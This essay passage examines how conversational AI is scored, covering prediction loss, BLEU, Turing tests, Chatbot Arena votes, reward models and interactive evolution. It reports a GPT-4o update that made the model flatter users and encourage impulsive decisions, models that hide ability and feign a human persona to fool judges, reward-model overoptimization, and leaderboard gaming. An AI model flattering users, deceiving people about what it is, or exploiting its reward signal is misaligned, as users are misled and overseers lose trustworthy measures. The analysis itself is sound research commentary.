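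A computer can score more than definite results like those in Go. It can score almost anything at least badly, and it can predict how a person would rate a reply. Landgrebe and Smith discuss rewards that researchers had already used for conversation, including the number of turns per session. They reasonably object that these rewards are not meaningful, but the weakness of these proxies doesn't show that conversation has nothing to score.

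The number of possible conversations doesn't show that they vary too much to learn from. If a speaker can choose from a thousand remarks at each turn, four turns allow 10¹² different exchanges. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and programs that have encountered only a minute fraction of them beat the best human players, because similar positions call for similar moves. Whether conversation can be learned depends on whether it also has regularities that carry over to new cases.

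Landgrebe and Smith would reply that Go has fixed rules, whereas a speaker may say something that no outsider could have foreseen, such as Jack's answer to Mary. But a machine in Jack's place would only need to give one of the many answers that would make sense to Mary, rather than Jack's exact answer.

### Next-word prediction as a substitute measure

Language models got around the scoring problem by learning to predict text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, or loss, over a text of T tokens w₁, …, w_T is

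L = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

Suppose a woman in a story leaves her keys in the car, and a later sentence includes "so she went back to the car". The model's loss on the word "car" is 1 bit if it gave that word a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave it a probability of 1/1,024.

This measure meets all the practical conditions for a fitness function, and nobody has to mark the answers because the text supplies the correct ones. It also provides much more information than Turing's rewards and punishments. One correct token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can convey up to 15.6 bits, whereas a yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit.

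The method also avoids one of the mathematical objections. Landgrebe and Smith rule out several older kinds of model because these assume that each step depends only on the one before, or that changes follow a normal distribution. Neither is true of dialogue. But the probability of any sequence of words can be written exactly as

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}),

without either assumption. A language model estimates the factors on the right, using as much of the earlier text as it can take in. Mary's third remark can therefore affect its prediction of what follows the seventh.

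The loss measures how well the model predicts what other people wrote, not how well it converses, because the model doesn't converse with anyone during this training. If a false belief is more common in the text than the truth, the model lowers its loss by predicting the false belief. Landgrebe and Smith noticed a related problem in earlier chatbots, which often answered "I don't know" because that reply was common in their training data.

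Even so, a model needs many of the skills of a good conversationalist to predict dialogue well. It has to keep track of who is speaking, what each person wants and what they said ten turns earlier. Models got better at conversation as their loss fell because reducing the loss partly depended on conversational skill, much as our ancestors' survival did.

A model trained only in this way tends to continue a text rather than answer it. It may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam. Developers therefore had people compare replies and trained the models towards the replies those people preferred. This second stage did involve judging conversation, but it relied on people's choices rather than a definition of a good reply.

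Landgrebe and Smith knew about next-word prediction. Their paper describes GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and dismisses it because it correctly answered only 4.1% of the questions in its one dialogue-related test. This assessment was fair to GPT-2 but poorly predicted what next-word prediction could achieve. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even researchers at Brown University (2026) who deny that language models are truly intelligent wrote that the models had by many measures passed Turing's test.

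### A good score is not enough

The loss could serve as a fitness function, but nobody trained these language models with a genetic algorithm. Their training uses calculus to work out how a small change in each of billions of numbers would affect the loss, then adjusts them all at once. A genetic algorithm uses only each candidate's score.

The easiest case for evolution is one in which each correct digit among Turing's 10⁹ binary digits raises the score independently of the rest. Even then, the simple mutate-and-keep algorithm would need up to e·n·Hₙ evaluations, or about 58 billion, which would take about 1,800 years at one per second. In a real program, the effect of one digit depends on many others, which makes the search much harder.

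Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, reviewed the results of evolutionary computation and found that nobody evolves non-trivial software from scratch without human intervention. He considered several explanations and concluded that the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* makes the more modest observation that evolutionary methods generally give satisfactory results only after a great deal of tuning.

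AlphaEvolve's successes show that evolution can be useful once something else has learned how programs work. They don't contradict Yampolskiy, because AlphaEvolve starts from a program that a person supplies and gets its mutations from a model trained on human writing. Evolution may be useful for conversation in the same way. A search that starts with a trained language model and varies its instructions has far less to discover than one that starts with random code, but it still needs a way to tell which version converses better.

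### What language models refute and what they leave standing

Language models refute two of the claims from 2019. There was enough data, and there was a usable training signal, even though it didn't measure conversation. A person who read eight hours a day for 70 years at 250 words a minute would get through about three billion words, while developers now train models on trillions of tokens. Records of how people understood each other turned out not to be essential, probably because people's replies reveal much of what they understood.

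But nobody has written V, the value of a conversation, as a formula. Next-word prediction needs text that people wrote, and the later training needs people to say which replies they like. Neither provides a way to calculate whether a reply is good. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep improving a model by evolution, because a prediction score can't distinguish between two chatbots that predict text equally well, even if one flatters its users and the other tells them when they are wrong.

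Landgrebe and Smith could also object that typed messages are only part of human dialogue. Their account includes gestures, facial expressions and interruptions, which Turing's game excludes by design. A model that does well in writing may still misjudge a pause in a spoken conversation. But the chatbots they dismissed in 2019 also exchanged text, and their prediction failed for text chatbots.

### The replies

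Hastings (2024), in *In Our Own Image*, introduces a collection of replies to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, which came out a few months before ChatGPT. In one reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2024) says "cannot" might mean either that nobody currently knows how to model a system such as the human brain or that no method could ever exist. Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith offer evidence for the first and conclude the second. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about minds or conversation.

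The same distinction applies to scoring. Many people have looked for a formula for good conversation and haven't found one. This is some evidence that a formula is hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

Rapaport also argues that a machine needn't be perfect, since people miss puns and respond badly in emergencies too. This is convincing about chatbots, which can be good to talk to despite occasional mistakes, but less so about the fitness functions that score them, because an occasional scoring mistake can ruin a long search.

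Krinkin (2024), in *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence*, accepts that an isolated machine can't have general intelligence but rejects the claim about data. He notes that models can train on far more text than a person could ever read, and he expected machines to win Turing's imitation game soon, as easily as they win at chess. In his view, this would not make them intelligent, because people often converse automatically, following familiar patterns to a familiar end. He would replace the imitation game with a "cooperation game", in which a person and a machine work on a problem that neither could initially solve alone and develop new concepts along the way.

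Krinkin's game would give a conversation something close to an end state, because the partners either solve the problem or fail. It would be useful for scoring a research assistant, but it has little to do with comforting a friend. A strong partner could also hide the weaknesses of a poor one.

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland supports the book's case against general intelligence, including what it says about language, but doubts its reassurance that machines will never rule the world. He argues that a computer is not in the world and so can't distinguish an object from a representation of it, and he concludes that chatbots will always be unreliable. "Always" goes further than his argument supports, since developers can connect a model to instruments, databases and programs that check its answers. But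 he identifies a real limitation of next-word prediction, which compares a model's output only with other text, not with the facts.

By 2026, much of the debate was about what language models' fluency shows. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argued that the models already have human-level intelligence. Rapaport notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that others still deny that the models have passed Turing's test.

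The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book keeps the core argument and applies it to language models. In their response to the 2024 collection, they say that a language model merely computes the most likely continuation of its input and understands nothing. They say a chatbot can react to what people type but can't sustain a conversation that meets demanding psychological needs.

"Most likely" is no longer quite accurate, because developers use training on human preferences to move a model away from what people would most probably have written. Researchers can test the claim about psychological needs by surveying chatbot users and following them over time. Whether a model understands anything is a different kind of question, because a fitness function for conversation can act only on what an evaluator can observe. If two programs gave the same replies in every conversation, selection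 on those replies could not favour the one that understood them.

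## Measures of conversation that have been tried

Developers have to decide which version of a chatbot to release without a formula for good conversation. They have scored things that are easier to observe: how closely a reply matches one that a person wrote, how often judges mistake the program for a person, which of two replies users vote for, and which reply a trained model predicts users would prefer.

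### Word overlap with a human reply

The cheapest method takes a recorded conversation, has the program write the next reply, and counts the words it shares with what the real person said. The usual formula is BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation:

BLEU-N = b · (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N)^(1/N)

Pₙ is the fraction of n-word sequences in the program's reply that also appear in the person's reply, and b is a penalty that falls below 1 if the program's reply is shorter than the person's. If any Pₙ is zero, the whole score is zero.

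Suppose a friend asks whether to call her sister, and the person in the recording answered "I would call her".

| Program's reply | Matching words | Matching word pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would not call her | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.63 |
| Give your sister a ring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The opposite advice scores 0.63 out of 1, and the same advice in other words scores nothing.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared BLEU and several similar measures with human judgments. They took 20 casual exchanges from Twitter and 20 technical ones about the Ubuntu operating system, prepared five replies to each, and had 25 volunteers from a computer science department rate every reply from 1 to 5. BLEU-2 did best on Twitter, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but its correlation on Ubuntu was only 0.04. None of the measures correlated significantly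 with the ratings on Ubuntu. BLEU-4, which other researchers had been using to evaluate chatbots, was practically zero for all but four of the replies.

The volunteers, however, agreed with each other. When Liu and colleagues split them at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95. So the replies did differ in quality, and people could see this without a formula, but BLEU scores did not reflect most of the difference. This counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that conversation offers nothing to score, though rating one reply is much easier than rating a whole conversation.

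Some measures compared meanings instead of words. They represented each word as a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar contexts had similar lists. These measures did no better. In one exchange, somebody wrote that they had never felt sadder, and a reply that began "i know, i'm just so happy for you" scored well. Liu and colleagues think this was partly because the list for "happy" is similar to the list for "welcome", which was in the real reply.

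*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) found even lower correlations between word overlap and human ratings. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), the correlation between BLEU-4 and human ratings was −0.883, so higher scores tended to go with lower ratings.

A search that used word overlap as fitness would probably breed dull programs. Suppose 10% of people answer a question with "I don't know" and the rest all give different answers. A program that always says "I don't know" will match the recorded reply 10% of the time, while a program that gives one of the more interesting answers will match it far less often. The search would also favor programs that write replies of typical length. Liu and colleagues found that the average BLEU-2 score fell from 0.074 to 0.042 when the program's reply and the recorded one differed more in length, while people's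 ratings hardly changed.

### Passing for human

Turing's imitation game scores a program by its effect on a judge, so it needs no reference reply. An early candidate was Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that often turns the user's last remark into a question. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that Weizenbaum objected to viewing ELIZA this way, whereas the developers of PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoia, tested whether judges could tell it from real patients.

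In 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges at a contest in London that it was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. The persona gave judges a reason to overlook its clumsy English and ignorance. The organizers announced a pass because Turing had written that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* points out that this was Turing's prediction for about the year 2000, not a criterion for passing. Most researchers now require that judges do no better than chance at telling the program from a human.

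Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game in its original three-party form. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a program simultaneously on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The judges and human witnesses were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from a website that recruits paid participants. Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the judge they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang.

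| Program | Share of games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Judges chose GPT-5 with the persona over the real person in 59% of games, Llama 3.1 with the persona in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

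The result has also held in Finnish, a less common language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language and there is less of it to train on. They also had the model write its own role instructions. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be well above chance, but there was no sign of the easy detection that Segersven and Henttonen had predicted.

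### What judges go by

Jones and Bergen categorized the judges' questions and the reasons for their verdicts. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on the witness's writing style. Because language models tend to know too much, not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a program has to hide part of its ability in order to do well.

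In Finland, judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. They typically took slang or a missing comma as proof of a human author, but the model could produce both.

A program can also pass for human by evading questions. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier test with one witness at a time, in which ELIZA passed for human in 22% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%. ELIZA understands nothing and answers almost nothing, but some judges in the later experiments judged it human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Evasion is risky, however, because judges who based their verdict on how a witness handled questions, such as whether it always asked one back, were among the most accurate.

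In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in nearly three games out of four. This would be impossible if the test measured how human a witness is. Jones and Bergen conclude that it measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or doesn't fit their idea of an AI. These ideas change as people get used to chatbots, so the same program could score differently a few years later.

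### The Turing test as a fitness function

Jones and Bergen found their persona through a small search. They tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that did best. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. It made the model better at passing as human, but a model playing a reluctant teenager who hides what it knows is unlikely to give better advice. An evolutionary search over prompts would push the model further toward passing as human.

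The search would also require judges to spend about 8,300 hours in conversation, assuming 100 candidates, 1,000 generations and five minutes per game. The three-party version would double the total human time because each game needs a second person.

This allows each candidate only one game, and a single verdict is weak evidence of a candidate's ability. Suppose one candidate would pass for human in 60% of games and another in 50%. If each plays once, there is a 30% chance that only the better one passes, a 20% chance that only the worse one does, and a 50% chance that they tie. With a coin toss to break ties, selection picks the better candidate only 55% of the time. At that rate, a superior candidate takes about ten times as long to spread as it would with perfect comparisons. Each candidate would need about 200 games to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, which would bring the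 judges' time to 1.7 million hours.

A game that people play for fun might supply some of those hours. *Who are you?* describes an online game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats. Even one chat per player would total 50,000 hours. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, and in 60% of games where the partner was a program.

### Turning votes into ratings

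Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, collects simpler judgments. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Nobody has to define a good answer. But each vote compares only two models, and some models are paired with stronger opponents than others, so the operators need a way to combine the votes into one ranking.

They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference. On the scale that Arena took from chess,

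P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, their best-fitting ratings are 100 points apart. If B also wins 64 of 100 against C, A is 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two.

Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 60 of 100. No three ratings fit all these results, so a computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Here, neighboring ratings are 57 points apart, which implies that A should beat B 58% of the time and C 66%. The ratings always form a consistent order, even when the votes are circular.

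### Length, tone and emojis

Arena calculates its ratings from human votes, but voters choose quickly and often can't check the facts. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measured the effect of style on votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. This let them estimate each feature's effect on votes and the models' ratings at the same time. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rose.

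In a later analysis, Arena also looked at emojis and tone. Answers with a very positive tone won 64% of votes against neutral ones, the same share that a 100-point rating lead would produce. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them.

These corrections are useful but uncertain. A longer answer may win because it is padded or because it explains more, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate the two. The correction also covers only the features that somebody chose to measure. A search that used corrected ratings as fitness would gain nothing from extra length, but it could still gain from any unmeasured habit that voters like.

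### Choosing which version to enter

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented something close to such a search. Arena let companies test unreleased models privately and published a score only for the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they started the study after noticing that their own model appeared less often than others.

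As an experiment, they also entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. A company that can see both scores before releasing a model will naturally keep the higher-scoring version.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical models lie within each other's margins of error, which were about 21 points either way. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company would benefit from luck by picking the higher of two scores that differ only by chance. If 27 equally good models were tested with that precision, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average.

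Arena also pointed out that votes keep coming in after release, so the lucky part of a score soon disappears. It estimated the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. A simulation by Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent (100 points from 10 versions in one place, 50 points from 20 in another), and Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. Arena has the better argument about how much luck matters.

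But fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from the voters' taste, and collecting more of them only measures that advantage more precisely. Arena says that any substantial gain must reflect a real improvement in the model, which is true only if whatever wins votes counts as an improvement. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good to them. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". The experimental version was one of the models that dropped when Arena corrected for tone and emojis.

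Companies can also train on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from none to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judges the answers to ArenaHard's 500 questions, so the gain in human votes could be different.

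### Models that predict preferences

People can't vote on every candidate in a large search, but a model can learn to predict how they would vote. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same message, ask people which they prefer, and train a preference model, also called a reward model, that gives a score r(x, y) to a reply y to message x. The training uses the Bradley–Terry formula again:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

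If the model scores one reply 2 points above another, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model can then score any reply in a fraction of a second, including replies that nobody has seen.

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* presented an early measure of dialogue that learned from people's ratings. Its scores agreed with those ratings far better than word-overlap scores did. Preference models later became a standard part of chatbot training. A developer can generate many replies and keep the one the model scores highest, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

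Problems arise when the developer relies on the scores too heavily. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large preference model in place of human judgement, since asking people at every step would have cost too much. They treated this model's scores as the truth and called it the gold model. They trained smaller models on its choices, then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models while tracking how the gold model scored the chatbot.

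They plotted that score against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot's replies have moved from where they started. Picking the best of n replies produces a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The gold score followed simple curves:

- best of n: d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·ln d)

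The constants α and β depend on the size of the preference model and the amount of data it learned from. As d grows, the score rises, peaks and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

A common precaution is to penalize the chatbot for moving away from its original version. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance, so it was no better than stopping early. Larger chatbots gained less from the optimization, and the gap between their predicted and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones.

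Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate preference model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with judgements by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A correction for length, like Arena's, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

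*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work usually took the preference model as given, without asking how much optimization the data behind it can support. It treats the distance moved and the number of human comparisons as two separate budgets. People compared replies that the chatbot used to give, so the further a search moves from those replies, the less we can infer from their choices about the new ones. This distance is harder to control with evolution than with picking the best of n, because each generation starts from the previous winners and moves further away.

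### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

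Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and released it, although some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The testers had no measurements to support their concern, and none of the release tests measured flattery.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

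The trial with users was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training: thumbs up and down, choices between two replies, and how much people used the product. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns like theirs even when the measurements look good, and will test for flattery directly. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

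### Reactions and results

Word overlap compares a program's reply with one person's reply to the same remark. The Turing test records a judge's guess about whether the other party is human, Arena records a visitor's choice between two replies, and a preference model predicts such choices. All four rely on people's reactions during the conversation or just after it, and none measures how the conversation affected the person later.

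Ratings are close to the right measure for a joke, because a joke succeeds if it makes people laugh. They are a poor measure of medical advice, because people can rate false reassurance higher than accurate advice.

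## Letting people choose the parents

People who can recognize a good candidate but can't say what makes it good can choose the parents themselves, a method called interactive evolution. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) defines it as evolutionary computation with a human user in place of the fitness function.

1. The program generates a handful of random candidates and shows them to the user, or plays them if they are sounds.
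2. The user picks one or more favourites.
3. The program mutates the favourites, and crosses them if there are several, to fill the next screen.
4. The user picks again, and continues until satisfied or tired.

The user applies a criterion even though nobody writes a formula. Each pick ranks some candidates above the rest, and selection needs only a ranking. The user may be unable to put the criterion into words and may change it from one screen to the next.

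### Biomorphs and evolved images

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the program that started the field for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, to show how small changes can add up under repeated selection. It draws branching figures called biomorphs from nine whole numbers, which act as genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) describes the procedure. The program draws a stem, then two branches from its end, then two more from the end of each branch, and so on. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets the number of stages. Four stages give 15 lines and eight give 255. A mutation raises or lowers one gene by one.

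Each screen showed a parent and its offspring, and the user clicked on one to make it the next parent. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins remembers eight offspring per screen, but a correction gives the number as fourteen. He had hoped for willows and cedars and "never imagined it would evolve anything but treelike shapes," but within hours he was breeding shapes that looked like insects.

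It was much harder to breed a particular shape. In *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly writes that Dawkins offered $1,000 to anyone who could reproduce a chalice he had found by chance. Thomas Reed, a software engineer, found it in about 40 hours, but he spent 38 of them editing the genes directly. "There is no way I could have found it by breeding," Reed said. Two other people found it within weeks of Reed, also mainly by editing.

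One reason may be that users can only pick from the variants that mutation produces. Martin and colleagues examined all 46 million combinations of genes within a limited range and found that some shapes arise from far more combinations than others. The common shapes tend to be simple. In their simulations, a fairly good shape that appeared often could take over the population before a better but rarer one appeared.

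Karl Sims applied the method to pictures. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991) describes images whose genotype is a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its coordinates. A mutation can change a number, swap one function for another, or put the whole formula inside a new function, so the formulas can grow. Users saw 20 to 40 images at a time and chose one or two as parents. Interesting images often took 10 to 40 generations. Sims thought this was probably much faster than designing such formulas by hand. Users usually stopped trying to understand the formulas.

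The computer also did some of the selecting. It estimated how long each formula would take to draw and replaced the slow ones before the user saw them. Speed is easy to measure, so Sims could automate that check and leave the user to judge appearance.

For *Genetic Images* (1993), an exhibit shown in Paris and elsewhere, Sims arranged 16 screens in an arc, and visitors chose images by standing in front of them. Sims points out that five choices from 16 images allow over a million paths. Those five choices supply only 20 bits of information. A user who picks one of 15 candidates on each of 20 screens supplies at most 20 · log₂ 15, or about 78 bits, while an uncompressed colour image of 500 by 400 pixels takes 4.8 million bits. The user therefore contributes very little of the final picture, and the rest comes from the encoding and from chance. Turing saw this limit in teaching by rewards and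 punishments.

### What people have bred

Takagi surveyed about 250 papers, and computer graphics was the largest category, with 42. Industrial design had 29, retrieval from databases 20, music 17, and the fitting of hearing aids 14. In many of these projects, only the user could judge the result. Nobody else can hear what a hearing aid sounds like to its wearer, for example. Other projects relied on expertise:

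- Professional tasters in Berlin evolved a mixture of five kinds of coffee bean until they couldn't tell it from a target blend.
- Doctors chose among image filters for medical scans.
- Witnesses chose among faces to build up a likeness of a suspect, which spared them from having to describe each feature.

Geophysicists used the method to infer conditions underground from measurements at the surface. Their problem was much like Schoenauer's, in which a standard formula had given high scores to impossible piles of rock. A genetic algorithm proposed starting conditions for a simulation, and an expert judged whether the results were plausible. This let the expert apply knowledge that nobody had written down. The process was slow because some simulations took 30 minutes to an hour.

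Human selection was most useful to people who lacked the skill to make what they wanted themselves. In one experiment, people lit a computer-generated figure to create a given impression, either by hand or by interactive evolution. Interactive evolution helped people with little or no experience but made no significant difference for experienced designers, who already knew which lights to move.

### Three hundred judgements

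Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 to 20 generations, because people get tired. The population can be no larger than the number of candidates that fit on the screen or, for sounds, the number the user can remember. Twenty screens of 15 candidates require 300 judgements. The table compares this with automatic searches from earlier sections and shows how long a person would need at one screen of 15 per minute.

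| Search | Candidates | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| One user, 20 screens | 300 | 20 minutes |
| Typical AlphaEvolve run | over 5,000 | over 5 hours |
| Genetic algorithm on a 64-digit string | 61,334 | 68 hours |
| FunSearch | about 1,000,000 | 1,100 hours |

A minute is a reasonable time to judge 15 pictures, but 15 melodies of 20 seconds each take five minutes to play once. The jazz program GenJam saved time by having the listener press a key for good or bad while the music played, so each judgement applied to a few notes rather than a whole solo.

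Coarser ratings also help. Few people can say whether a picture deserves 62 points or 63, and trying to decide is tiring. Takagi reports that a scale of five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue. The lost precision noticeably slowed the search only after dozens or hundreds of generations, and these searches usually run for just 10 or 20.

People are also inconsistent. They rate each candidate against the others on the screen, so the same picture may get a high rating in the first generation and a low one in the tenth. Takagi cites simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, in which this did little harm. One reason is that any result the user can't tell from the ideal is good enough. A change of mind is different from random fluctuation. Dawkins lost nothing when he gave up willows for insects, because he had no fixed goal. But a witness whose memory of a suspect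 shifted towards the faces on the screen could end up with a convincing face that didn't look like the suspect.

Fatigue was still a problem in 2026, when *What Should an LLM Know?*, a paper on tuning software, repeated Takagi's point that people can make only a small number of judgements. In one of its methods, a language model proposes a short list of rules about good settings, and experts review the list over a few brief emails instead of judging candidates. One judgement can then apply to thousands of candidates, but a written rule, like any stated measure, can have gaps.

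### Sharing the work

An obvious way to reduce fatigue is to involve more people. The Living Image Project, which ran on the web from September 2006 to November 2007, let visitors vote for their favourite images and bred a new generation after every 300 votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations, about as many as one determined user could complete in a single session. Voters also had no way to coordinate, so one group's choices could cancel out another's.

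Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, let users breed images. Each user saw 15 images, chose between one and 14 as parents, and repeated this until an image seemed worth publishing. Anyone could then start from a published image and take it in a new direction, which the developers call branching, while the original stayed on the site. Users did not have to agree with one another, and an image could accumulate hundreds of generations without exhausting any single user.

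The genotype was a network of simple functions that turned each pixel's position into a colour. Networks started small and could grow by mutation. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) show in *Picbreeder* that networks bred by random choice produce patterns with some structure, but nothing recognizable. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, bred faces, animals, landscapes and planets.

By August 2010, the site had over 500 registered users and more than 7,500 published images, produced by over 155,000 selections. The average published image had taken about 20 generations in its last session and 151 in total, counting those behind the nearly ten earlier published images it descended from. Stanley reports almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, so growth had slowed considerably.

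Secretan and colleagues point out that only 2% of the 763 top-rated images had taken 20 generations or fewer, so a lone user would probably not have found the others. But this doesn't show that longer breeding makes better pictures. The rest of the top-rated images had taken 154 generations on average, almost the same as the average for all published images. Among all rated images, the correlation between generations and ratings was only 0.088.

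The work was also shared very unevenly. One user published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the total in 2010, and the ten most active users produced over half of the top-rated ones. Most visitors only looked. Branching also works only if people are happy to go in different directions. That suits a gallery, where each picture needs to please only somebody, but a team that needs one good design still has to agree on which branch to follow. (What Picbreeder's users discovered by having no common goal belongs to the later discussion of search without objectives.)

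Artbreeder, a later site named after Picbreeder, let people collaboratively breed images generated by neural networks trained on existing pictures. Users could start with realistic faces instead of breeding faces from abstract patterns, as Picbreeder's users had to.

### A model of one person's taste

The other main remedy is to fit a model to the user's choices and use it to score candidates the user never sees. Sims suggested in 1991 that a system might learn from many people's selections what makes an image successful. Takagi describes a simple version for a single user. The program predicts the rating of each new candidate from the ratings of similar ones, scores 200 candidates this way, and shows the user the best ten.

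A rough calculation shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose a user's liking for random candidates is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's scores are also normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 with the user's liking.

| Who chooses | Average liking for the winner |
|---|---|
| User, from 10 random candidates | 1.5 |
| Model alone, from 200 | 1.4 |
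| Model shortlists 10 of 200, user picks one | 2.4 |
| User, from all 200 | 2.7 |

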